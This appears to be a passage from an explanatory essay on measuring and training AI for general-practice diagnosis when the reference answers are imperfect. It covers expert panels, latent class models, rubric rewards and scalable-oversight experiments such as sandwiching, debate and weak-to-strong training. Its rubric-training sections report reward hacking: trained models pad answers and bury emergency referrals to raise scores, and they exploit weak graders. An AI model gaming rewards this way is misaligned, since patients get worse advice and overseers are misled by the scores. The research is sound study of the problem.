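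A careful researcher might assume that patients who had no X-ray resemble those who had one and share their age, symptoms and smoking history. That assumption fails if the GP ordered an X-ray because the patient looked grey, but didn't record it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what researchers can work out when the decision-maker saw unrecorded information. For some measures of error, they can establish only a range. To get a single figure, they must assume that the recorded facts account for who was tested and that every kind of patient had some chance of a test.

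De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. For example, if GPs never X-ray young non-smokers, there are no results from such patients to extrapolate from. The researchers propose using the experts' decision in place of the missing outcome in cases where experts consistently decide the same way. In general practice, however, this would assume that GPs are right whenever they are consistent, which is one of the things a safety test should check.

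### When the model influences the reference

Incorporation bias, which affected the VAMPIRE trial's blood tests, can also arise when a GP sees a model's answer before giving the reference diagnosis. Suppose a GP and a model, working separately, would give the same diagnosis in 70 of 100 consultations. If the GP sees the model's suggestion first and adopts it in half of the other 30, they will agree in 85, even though the model is no more accurate.

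*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this bias inflates both sensitivity and specificity. It often occurs when the reference standard relies on a clinician's judgment, because clinicians tend to use the test under study to reach it. A positive result can also prompt experts to look harder for disease, even if the test is not formally part of their decision.

The usual precaution is to hide the result from whoever decides the reference answer. *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol* describes a primary care study of a rule for diagnosing heart failure, which could be used alone or with a blood test. The rule uses the patient's sex, any previous heart attack, crackling sounds in the lungs and swollen ankles. An expert panel first decides, without seeing these four facts or the blood test result, whether each patient has heart failure. It then considers whether the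 four facts change its view. This limits the bias, but the panel starts without information a doctor would normally want.

Hiding a language model's suggestion may not be enough to keep the panel's judgment independent of AI. If an AI scribe wrote the note the panel reads, it has already influenced which facts the panel sees.

### Panels and follow-up

A panel can correct one doctor's errors if the other members don't share them. Suppose three doctors each have the 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity of the first example and make mistakes independently. A majority vote then has a sensitivity of 89.6% and a specificity of 99.3%. A perfect model would appear to have a sensitivity of 93% when judged against this panel, up from 64% against a single doctor. If all three doctors make the same mistakes, because they read the same incomplete note or learned the same rule of thumb, the vote is no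 more accurate than one doctor's answer.

*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used panels. Of the studies that gave the panel's size, 46% used a panel of two. Almost all the studies showed their experts a paper summary of the case. Only 36% explained how the panel handled disagreements, and 83% left out key information about the method.

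Panels are now common in research on medical AI. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, found 318 studies that used them, and 31% of those studies tested software such as AI. The median panel had three experts. Discussion does not guarantee a better answer than voting, because "strong personalities" can have a large influence on a consensus meeting, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*.

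Delayed follow-up, as in VAMPIRE, adds information that no panel could have had at the first visit. Relying on it means assuming that a disease present at that visit will become apparent during follow-up, that the patient stays in contact, and that any disease found later was already there. Treatment can make the first assumption false by curing a disease before anyone confirms it.

Researchers can combine the two methods by giving a panel the patient's later records. Bertens and colleagues found that 27% of the studies they reviewed did this. *The LEADING guideline* sets reporting standards for panels that use several sources of information collected over time. Better reporting helps readers judge a panel's answer, but it does not make the answer correct.

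### Scoring a model when the experts disagree

Most studies reduce the experts' opinions to one correct answer before they score a model. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) tested what this hides. Their models chose among 419 skin conditions using three photographs of each case. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought possible. Earlier researchers had given a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, then treated the condition with the most points as the correct answer.

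Stutz and colleagues instead generated 1,000 plausible versions of the reference answers. The versions varied more when the dermatologists disagreed or when the researchers assumed the dermatologists were less reliable. In at least a quarter of the cases, there was significant uncertainty about which condition should be ranked first. Top-3 accuracy could differ by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst versions, which is enough to change which model a developer would choose.

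Six dermatologists disagreed about whether one of the photographs showed a haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels), a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or something else. One model included haemangioma but not melanoma among its three suggestions, and its list contained the top condition in 70% of the versions. Another model listed both, and its list contained the top condition in 100% of the versions. If researchers had settled on haemangioma as the single correct answer, both models would have received full marks, even though the first left out a possible melanoma.

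Asking more dermatologists might not have settled such cases. Stutz and colleagues informally discussed the most uncertain ones with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and little of it to mistakes. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases remained unclear. Tests of disposition may have the same problem, because the right answer depends largely on a case's risk level.

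*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin toss to explain why disagreement among experts makes it hard to tell good performers from bad ones. If 60% of experts give the majority answer, another expert has a 60% chance of giving it too. Over 100 such questions, that expert has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. If 90% of experts give the majority answer, the chance is 99%. Someone who guesses between two options will score about 50 in both cases, so an expert and a guesser get similar scores on questions that divide the experts almost evenly.

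Elangovan and colleagues studied 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority label 95% of the time when all five had agreed, and 63% of the time when only three had. In spotting medical devices such as tubes, the radiologists beat two leading models by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale when the labels were unanimous. On the most disputed X-rays, the models did slightly better. An average over all the X-rays would have hidden the models' weakness on those with unanimous labels.

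The researchers therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. Cases with a clear reference answer make a fairer test, but in general practice they also tend to be easier. A model could do well on them and still handle undifferentiated presentations badly. Agreement among experts also doesn't prove that they are right. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) reports that experts agree only moderately even when diagnosing skin disease from tissue samples, the usual gold standard.

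### Statistical corrections and shared mistakes

If a researcher knows the doctor's sensitivity and specificity, algebra can correct the model's score. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares several methods for doing this. They assume that the model and the doctor make their errors independently: once it is settled whether a patient is ill, knowing that the doctor was wrong says nothing about whether the model was wrong too. Under that assumption,

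corrected sensitivity = (doctor's specificity × patients the model flags − patients only the model flags) / (patients the doctor flags − (1 − doctor's specificity) × all patients)

For the perfect model in the first example, this gives (0.95 × 100 − 20) / (125 − 50), or 100%, which is right. For the model that copies the doctor, it gives (0.95 × 125 − 0) / 75, or 158%. A sensitivity above 100% is impossible, so the researcher would at least know that something was wrong.

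Partial copying is harder to notice because the result doesn't look suspicious. Suppose a model is exactly as accurate as the doctor, misses 12 of the 20 ill patients the doctor misses, and shares 5 of the doctor's 45 false alarms. If the errors were independent, about 4 misses and 2 false alarms would coincide. With the larger overlap, the formula gives a sensitivity of 94%, when the true figure is 80%.

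Latent class models treat each patient's true condition as hidden (latent) and estimate it from the pattern of answers, without requiring anyone's accuracy to be known in advance. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to do this when several doctors assess the same patients. Their method starts with a provisional answer for each patient, such as the majority view, and uses it to estimate how often each doctor errs. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate doctors, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

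Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that researchers can estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests without a correct reference answer if they apply both tests to two populations with different rates of disease. Two yes-or-no tests sort each population into four groups. If the population's size is known, the size of the fourth group follows from the other three, so each population supplies three independent numbers, six in all. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates. A researcher could use a city practice and a rural one, for example, but would have to assume that each test is equally accurate in both.

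Both methods, in their original form, also assume that errors are independent. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated what happens when that assumption is false. Each simulated data set contained results for 500 people on four similar blood tests and a bacterial culture. In one scenario, the four blood tests tended to miss the same infected people. A latent class model that assumed independence then underestimated the culture's specificity. The model's 95% uncertainty interval for that specificity should contain the true value in about 95% of simulations, but did so in only 8.3%.

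The culture's estimated accuracy was too low because the culture was often the only test to detect an infection. When it was positive and all four blood tests were negative, the calculation tended to count the positive result as a false alarm. The same could happen to Model B from the earlier example. If several doctors and Model A all miss the diagnosis in the same three patients, a latent class model will probably count Model B's three correct diagnoses as errors.

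Treating the culture as a perfect reference gave even worse results. When Keddie and colleagues did this, they underestimated the specificity of the blood tests by 10% to 20%, and their intervals never contained the true value. So a latent class model may be worth using even when its assumptions are doubtful, as long as nobody treats its estimates as the truth.

Newer versions allow for shared errors, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that the analyst then has to know which tests share them. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes further models of this kind. The choice of assumption can change the estimates considerably. When Keddie and colleagues reanalysed data from 320 feverish patients in Thailand, they estimated the culture's sensitivity at 61% with independent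 errors, and at 67% or 74% under two assumptions about shared errors.

Doctors and AI systems find some of the same cases hard. For *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained 25 image models to recognise skin lesions. They found 823 images that every model in the comparison misclassified, whereas chance would have produced no more than about three. The models had learned from overlapping data, which could explain some of these shared errors. But when six experienced dermatologists assessed a sample of these images, only 29.6% of their assessments were correct, compared with 66.2% for images that all the models had classified correctly.

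Mistaken labels are unlikely to be the main cause. The researchers could trace the labels of 254 of the difficult images, and tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those labels. Some of the images were blurred, which would hinder both doctors and models. In general practice, an incomplete note such as the tired woman's can mislead a GP, a panel and a language model in the same way. Training a model on doctors' answers also makes it more likely to repeat their mistakes.

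### What no recorded harm can show

If a system advises *n* patients and none comes to harm, the upper 95% limit on the risk of harm is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If the risk is *p* per patient, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the highest risk still reasonably compatible with the result, taken as the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the rule is suitable for samples of more than 30.

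A study that finds no harm in 1,000 patients therefore cannot rule out a risk of 3 per 1,000, the rate at which the doctors in the second example missed serious illness. A study that finds no harm in 10,000 cannot rule out a risk of 3 per 10,000, which would mean about 100,000 harmed patients a year over the roughly 340 million annual consultations in English general practice. A study would need 30,000 patients, with no harm to any of them, to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, and a randomized trial comparing two such low risks would need many more.

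*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule applies separately to each group of patients. If only 50 of the 1,000 patients were pregnant, the upper limit for pregnant patients is 3/50, or 6%.

The calculation also assumes that the researchers would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for it and for how long. If the follow-up would detect only 7 of every 10 harmed patients, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.3/*n*. If the follow-up relied on patients returning to report problems, the share it would detect may be unknown, and then *n* alone does not give an upper limit.

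## What a model learns from doctors' records, doctors' ratings and patient outcomes

A mistake in a reference answer gives a model the wrong score. When developers train on the same answers, the mistake also changes how the model behaves, because training adjusts the model to raise its score. That score can be based on what doctors wrote, doctors' ratings of the model's answers, rubrics, confirmed diagnoses or what happened to patients.

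### Imitating doctors

Imitation training makes a model give higher probability to the words doctors wrote. For each fragment of text, the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that fragment based on the text before it. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often doctors continue the same text in each way. If GPs tend to write "mild anaemia" in the notes of tired patients with slightly low haemoglobin, a model with the lowest possible penalty writes it equally often, and a model that was more careful than the GPs would score worse.

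A model trained to imitate doctors also copies their decisions without the reasons for them. Suppose 100 patients with a cough have identical notes, and GPs send ten of them to hospital because they look grey, but nobody writes that down. The model gets the best training score the notes allow by giving every patient a 10% probability of being sent to hospital. If it then recommends the most likely decision for each patient, it sends nobody, and all ten ill patients stay at home. If it instead picks patients at random with that 10% probability, it sends about ten, of whom on average only one is ill.

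Recorded consultations include details that notes leave out, such as the safety-netting advice that the tired woman's GP gave but never wrote down. But a model trained on recordings would also learn doctors' habits. If it were trained on the consultations that Russell and colleagues analysed, it would learn to tell patients to watch their symptoms without saying for how long, about as often as those GPs did.

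### Whether health records rule out correct diagnosis

Williams and colleagues make a stronger claim in *The Inefficacy of Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2026). They argue that a model trained on electronic health records cannot converge on correct diagnoses, however many records it sees. Let θ₀ be the true relationship between symptoms and diseases, and θ* the relationship a model would learn from unlimited records. They write

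θ* = θ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃

where the φ terms are biases that more data does not reduce. The first comes from errors in recording symptoms. The second comes from patients with several diseases, which can hide or amplify each other's symptoms. The third arises because records cover only people who sought care and received it.

They illustrate the first bias with heart failure. Suppose 80% of patients with heart failure are breathless, but hospital doctors record breathlessness in 90% of these patients and medical students in 60%. If the doctors write 40% of the notes and the students write the rest, the recorded rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 72%. More records bring a model's estimate closer to 72% rather than to the true 80%. It might estimate 68% from 100 patients, 71% from 10,000 and 72% from a million.

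This part of the argument is sound, because more data averages out random errors but not errors repeated throughout the data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar result for models trained on a less capable supervisor's labels. If those labels and the model's original data are both biased, combining them generally does not produce estimates that converge on the truth.

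But a permanent bias doesn't always lead to a wrong diagnosis. Suppose heart failure and a lung disease are equally common, and heart failure causes breathlessness in 80% of its patients while the lung disease does so in 20%. A breathless patient then has an 80% chance of having heart failure rather than the lung disease. A model that uses the 72% figure instead of 80% puts the chance at 78% (0.72 / 0.92) and still ranks heart failure first. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the biases, so they cannot show that the biases are large enough to change a diagnosis.

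A model used in a clinic also usually works from recorded symptoms. It has to estimate how likely a disease is given what doctors write down, and it can learn this from records. Recording errors do more damage when recording habits change, for instance when patients type in their own symptoms. Wrong diagnoses in the records are a more serious problem for general practice, but the equations for the first bias cover only symptoms.

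The second bias rests on the number of possible combinations of diseases, which is 2^*K* for *K* diseases. Williams and colleagues say that for 100 diseases this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but 2^100 is only about 10^30, and the usual estimate for atoms is around 10^80. They concede that many combinations never occur. A model, like a doctor, can also apply what it has learned about each disease to a new combination, although it may make mistakes where diseases interact.

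The third bias matters more when developers move a model to different patients, such as from insured Americans to people in another country, than when the model serves the kind of patients whose records it learned from. The whole argument also depends on records being the best training data available. But language models also learn from textbooks and research, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, may represent diseases better than the artificial data in their simulation.

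The researchers also tested GPT-4o on 50 cases from clinics in Bangladesh. Its first diagnosis matched the doctor-validated one in 62% of cases, and one of its top three matched in 72%. They then altered the lists of symptoms. The first diagnosis changed in 34% of cases when they replaced one symptom with a vague one such as "dry mouth", in 34% when they removed the main complaint, and in 8% when they added a vague symptom without removing any.

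The records Williams and colleagues used listed fewer than three symptoms on average, so removing one took away much of the evidence and might have changed a doctor's diagnosis too. They acknowledge that they did not give doctors the same test. They compare GPT-4o's 62% with 94.7% for ClinicalAssist, a diagnostic system whose pilot study Williams co-wrote, but ClinicalAssist had diagnosed all 50 cases correctly. The experiment also changed the model's prompts, not its training data, so it cannot show the effect of training on faulty records. The paper establishes that more records will not correct an error common to all of them, but it does not prove that correct diagnosis is impossible.

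### Doctors' ratings

Doctors can recognise a good answer that they would not have written themselves, so training on ratings could take a model beyond imitation. Usually the raters compare two answers to the same question, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

An answer that scores one point more than another should win 73% of comparisons. Developers then train the original model to write answers that get high scores. A perfect score would mean the model always wrote the answer raters liked best.

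Raters usually know nothing about the patient beyond the text they are judging. A doctor rating a clear explanation of mild anaemia written for the tired woman can't know that she takes a hay fever tablet. Any harm from the advice happens after the doctor has rated it. Patients' ratings could also discourage honesty about uncertainty, because patients can lose confidence in a doctor who admits to being unsure.

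*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that reward models that give one overall score tend to favour length and style. Doctors' preferences are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites earlier research in which physicians preferred a language model's answers to clinicians' answers on most of the qualities they rated. Those preferences do not show whether the model gave better advice or only wrote better.

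### Rubrics as rewards

With a rubric, the reward is the points an answer earns divided by the points available. Doctors, or increasingly another model, write the criteria, and a grading model checks the answer against each one. An answer gets a perfect score if the grader finds all of the listed merits and none of the listed faults, so a mistake that nobody listed does not lower the score.

Several recent medical models were trained with rubrics. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a Chinese model whose developers had focused on checking fixed answers. They switched to a simulated patient, built from anonymised records and conversations, and to rubrics that their system generates as the consultation proceeds. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a two-stage method for training a model to question patients. The developers first used a rubric written in advance for each query, then rubrics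 generated during training from four other models' answers and the model's own attempts. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that a reusable set of general rubrics trained models about as well as rubrics people had written for each case, and cost much less.

Scores usually rise after such training, but the rise can be misleading. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained models on 4,000 of the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, a public dataset with rubrics written by doctors, and tested them on the other 1,000. If those doctors tended to overlook a kind of error, the test wouldn't detect it.

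*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that training on medical rubrics can raise a model's score on the kind of criteria that training rewards while lowering its score on criteria doctors have agreed on. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage measured how well its answers met criteria specific to each case, the kind rewarded in training. Appropriateness measured how well they met the criteria doctors had agreed on, which the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer stated an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

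The trained model's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's. In one, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to about 10,900 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for the case. Two other language models compared pairs of answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. One picked the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs, and the other did so in 94%.

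The researchers blame adding up points. Suppose a rubric gives five points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and two points for each of five minor pieces of advice. An answer that gives all the minor advice but never mentions an ambulance earns 10 of 15 points, while one that says only "call an ambulance now" earns 5. To measure this incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming one more relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it.

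They then grouped the same criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. They also added conditions, such as delaying urgent care, that cancelled a group's points. Models trained this way reached 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage. Making answers 42% shorter without regrouping the criteria left appropriateness at 27.1.

The untrained model scored highest on appropriateness among these versions, partly because it gave cautious answers that left out most of what was in the case-specific rubrics. A model trained to imitate example answers from the same rubric dataset scored even higher, at 66.3, so the problem was the reward, not the data. A language model did all this scoring, although the researchers had checked it against physicians.

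Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had found a similar reversal and attributed it to what rubrics leave out. In the rubrics they examined, 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether its claims were true or whether it avoided something unwanted. Three leading models, acting as judges, chose the trained medical model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78% without it. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The two explanations are compatible, since a reward can omit some serious faults and let minor points make up for others.

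The grader can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of a model's newly gained credits that were for criteria all three stronger judges marked as unmet. This share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. A common error was giving full credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a similar error, in which an answer gets a high mark on a criterion but lacks the information or action the criterion requires.

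Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted single errors in answers to medical questions and graded both versions with rubrics. The score often did not change, in one case even when the altered answer recommended a hundred times the correct dose. Doctors and other clinicians checked a sample of the planted errors, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. Rubrics worked best when a criterion specifically mentioned the fact that had been altered. If an error leaves the score unchanged, training on that score does not teach the model to avoid the error.

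### Rewards for confirmed diagnoses

A developer can train a model without raters or rubrics by giving it one point when it names the disease that a test later confirmed, and zero otherwise. A perfect score would mean that the model had correctly diagnosed every confirmed case. Similar rewards have worked very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check every answer.

In general practice, only a minority of cases can be checked, such as the 18% of VAMPIRE patients who had a physical diagnosis after a year. Choosing only these cases also changes how common each disease appears to be. Stadje and colleagues estimate that 1,000 tired patients include about 28 with anaemia and 6 with cancer. If a developer kept only those 34 cases because laboratories can confirm both diseases, cancer would make up 18% of the training cases, compared with 0.6% of tired patients. The training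 cases would also include no patients whose tiredness went away without an explanation.

Giving a model one point for each correct diagnosis also treats every mistake as equally serious. Suppose that of 100 feverish children with the same early symptoms, 97 have a virus and 3 have meningitis. A model that always answers "virus" earns 97 points, the highest score possible, and misses every case of meningitis. The developer could give more points for identifying meningitis, but would then have to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case, which can't be determined from confirmed diagnoses. This reward also gives no credit for a sensible plan to wait and see.

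### Rewards for patient outcomes

Patients care about outcomes, so the most direct approach seems to be to reward a model for advice after which patients do well. A perfect score would mean the best results that advice could achieve, as far as follow-up recorded them. Harm that appeared after follow-up ended, or in a patient who never came back, would not count.

In ordinary records, outcomes also reflect which patients received which treatment. Suppose GPs send 100 patients with chest pain to hospital and 5 die within a month, while 1 of the 900 they keep at home dies. A model rewarded for survival would learn to keep patients at home, even though the hospital patients died more often because they were sicker. The developer can compare patients whose records look alike, but this fails when the GP acted on something unrecorded, which is also the problem with selective labels. Many treatments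 also have effects as small as the antibiotic's in the sore throat example, so one patient's recovery is almost no evidence of whether the prescription was right.

A developer might instead train a model only to predict outcomes and leave the decisions to doctors. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can do harm even if the predictions are accurate. Suppose a model sorts 200 older patients who have had a fall into 100 at high risk of moving to a care home within a year and 100 at low risk. With rehabilitation, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients move. The GPs decide that rehabilitation won't help the high-risk group and stop offering it to them, and 60 of them move instead of 40. The model then appears more accurate, because the 20 additional moves raise the share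 of movers it had flagged as high risk from 80% (40 of 50) to 86% (60 of 70).

A useful warning can look like a mistake in the records when treatment prevents the harm it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 children as at risk of serious infection, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. GPs treat all 100, and only 2 deteriorate. In the records, 98 of the warnings then look like false alarms, and a developer who retrains the model on those records will teach it to stop giving such warnings. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's predicted risks match patients' outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has not changed those outcomes.

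### Can people who know less train a model to give its best advice?

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used medical advice to pose a general question about training AI. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of text about illness and treatment. But it had learned to continue text, so it might answer a question about symptoms as a random internet user would. Cotra asked how people who had learned less about illness than the model could get it to give the best advice it was capable of, and how they could tell that it was doing so.

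Cotra proposed practising on cases in which some people know more than the model and others know less, and called this "sandwiching". For medical advice, doctors would first train a model with examples and feedback. People without medical training would then try to train an equally good one. They could split a question into easier parts, or have other models explain terms and summarise research, but could not use anything the doctors contributed. Researchers would then compare the two models. Cotra thought that if the same methods worked in many subjects, they might keep working once a model knew more than any expert.

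The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that training on human feedback produces answers that look good to people but may not be good. Wentworth expected any project judged entirely by human feedback to fail, and warned that such projects would also give the most impressive demonstrations, because their answers would be trained to look good to people, including investors and engineers. Wentworth thought sandwiching was the most promising part of the proposal because it confronts this problem, but saw an 80% chance that, without major conceptual progress, nobody would find a method that worked across subjects. Wentworth compared the problem to that of a business owner who needs a contract and works with a lawyer who does not know what the owner wants. Together they will usually produce a worse contract than an owner who knows the law, and centuries of practice have not solved this.

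Cotra agreed that looking good without being good was a major problem, and that the experts must stay out of the training entirely. But Cotra expected successful sandwiching to impress researchers more than plain human feedback would, and thought that attempting it could lead to the conceptual progress Wentworth wanted. Cotra thought too few people had worked on the problem for anyone to know whether it was fairly easy or very hard.

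Results from rubric training support Wentworth's objection. The trained models improved on the score that developers usually report, and their faults appeared only when researchers used criteria kept out of training.

Another commenter worried that medical advice was too easy a test, because developers could just train a model on expert advice. Cotra answered that training on expert advice would not be enough if the model could give better advice than the experts.

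Sandwiching has a further problem in general practice because it treats the experts' judgment as the target. People without medical training might learn to guide a model as well as GPs could, and the model would still call the tired woman's problem mild anaemia. The experiment would count as a success because it doesn't test whether the GPs are right.

### How much doctors agree about good advice

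One comment on Cotra's proposal held that people disagree little about the standards for judging medical advice, unlike moral advice. Borgohain and Mariathas provide a way to test this with their analysis of 60,896 judgments, in which 186 physicians decided whether a model's answer met a given HealthBench criterion. The judgments covered 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs.

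Much of the physicians' agreement could have come from chance, because they judged the criterion to be met about 77% of the time. Two physicians who answered at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35% of cases. Most cases had only two judges, so the figures correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.36. The physicians were also applying criteria already chosen for HealthBench, and they might have disagreed more about what the criteria should be.

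Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, so the physicians did not divide into strict and lenient markers. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on inconsistency in the same physician's judgments. Physicians can therefore share general standards and still apply them differently to a particular answer.

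The doctors disagreed most often about two everyday GP tasks, with disagreement rates of 30% on whether an answer sought enough further information and 26% on emergency referrals. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving raters fuller information might reduce disagreement, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

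### Experiments with weaker supervisors

Researchers have since tested whether a weaker supervisor can train or judge a stronger model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues as a test of sandwiching. In that study, people who could question an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than people working alone or the model alone.

In weak-to-strong training, a small model takes the place of the less knowledgeable person. It labels a set of questions, and a larger model learns from those labels. Researchers measure the result by the share of the gap that the larger model closes:

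gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

Suppose a supervisor scores 60% and a student trained on its labels scores 72%. If the student would have scored 80% with correct labels, it has recovered 60% of the gap between 60% and 80%. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that one existing method recovered 61% of the gap on science questions but −11% on yes-or-no reading questions, where the student did worse than its supervisor. A new method, which estimates whether the student can already answer a question, raised these figures to 65% and 15%.

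So a model can outperform its teacher, which is another reason to doubt that faulty records make correct diagnosis impossible. But *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found in mathematics that strong models also learn their teachers' mistakes. Removing the wrongly labelled questions could make the remaining set worse and weaken the model on hard questions. Keeping only confirmed diagnoses could have a similar effect in medicine. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies weak-to-strong training to biological reasoning, which is closer to medicine, and tries to pick out the most useful examples from those with unreliable labels.

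Other researchers change what the judge hears. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, while in consultancy, one model argues for a single answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles ordinary use, in which a person, such as a patient or GP, decides whether to accept one model's answer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) summarises experiments in which debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy, and in which models trained only to be persuasive helped non-experts find the right answer.

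*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate helps a weaker judge give more accurate rewards during training. It also cites 2025 research that compared several ways of supervising AI systems and found that all of them worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

Debate might help with the tired woman if one model objected that nobody had asked about tablets from the supermarket, but it could not supply her answer. These experiments also used questions with known answers, so the researchers could check whether the judge had chosen correctly. GPs could provide such answers mainly for cases confirmed by a test, and success on those would not show that the same supervision works for patients who never receive a diagnosis.

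## Tests on written cases with an agreed answer or a scoring rubric

A written test avoids the GP's difficulty because researchers settle the answers in advance. The test needs a set of written patient cases, questions about each one, and an answer key. The key may come from a biopsy or laboratory test on a real patient, the person who invented the case, a vote among doctors, or a scoring rubric.

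Researchers also decide how much information the model receives at the start. The simplest vignettes give all the facts in one paragraph, already sorted by someone who knows which ones matter. In others, the model has to ask questions to get the facts.

### Puzzles with a confirmed diagnosis

*The New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes hospital cases that were hard to solve, with the final diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 of these cases into a test called SDBench and used it to evaluate MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system they had built at Microsoft. A peer-reviewed version with newer results appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026.

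Each case opens with two or three sentences. One case describes a 29-year-old woman admitted to hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, which antibiotics had not helped. The player, who may be a doctor or an AI system, can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and gives only the information the player requests. It rejects vague requests, so the player has to order a particular blood test rather than "blood work".

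The published cases report only some of the tests a player might order. At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" to the rest, but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had it invent results that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

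A second language model compares the player's diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. The researchers counted a 4 or 5 as correct. A 4 means that the main disease is right, some detail is missing, and the patient's care would stay largely the same. To check this judge, physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with it on five, usually because they thought it too strict. Kappa was 0.87 for diagnoses that doctors had made and 0.70 for those from MAI-DxO. The judge may still have graded MAI-DxO just as reliably, because when almost every answer is right, two graders will agree on most of them by chance, and each disagreement lowers kappa more.

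MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper tests, and one checks the others' work. Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the five roles, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked early whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser, confirmed it with a blood test, and finished at a cost of $795.

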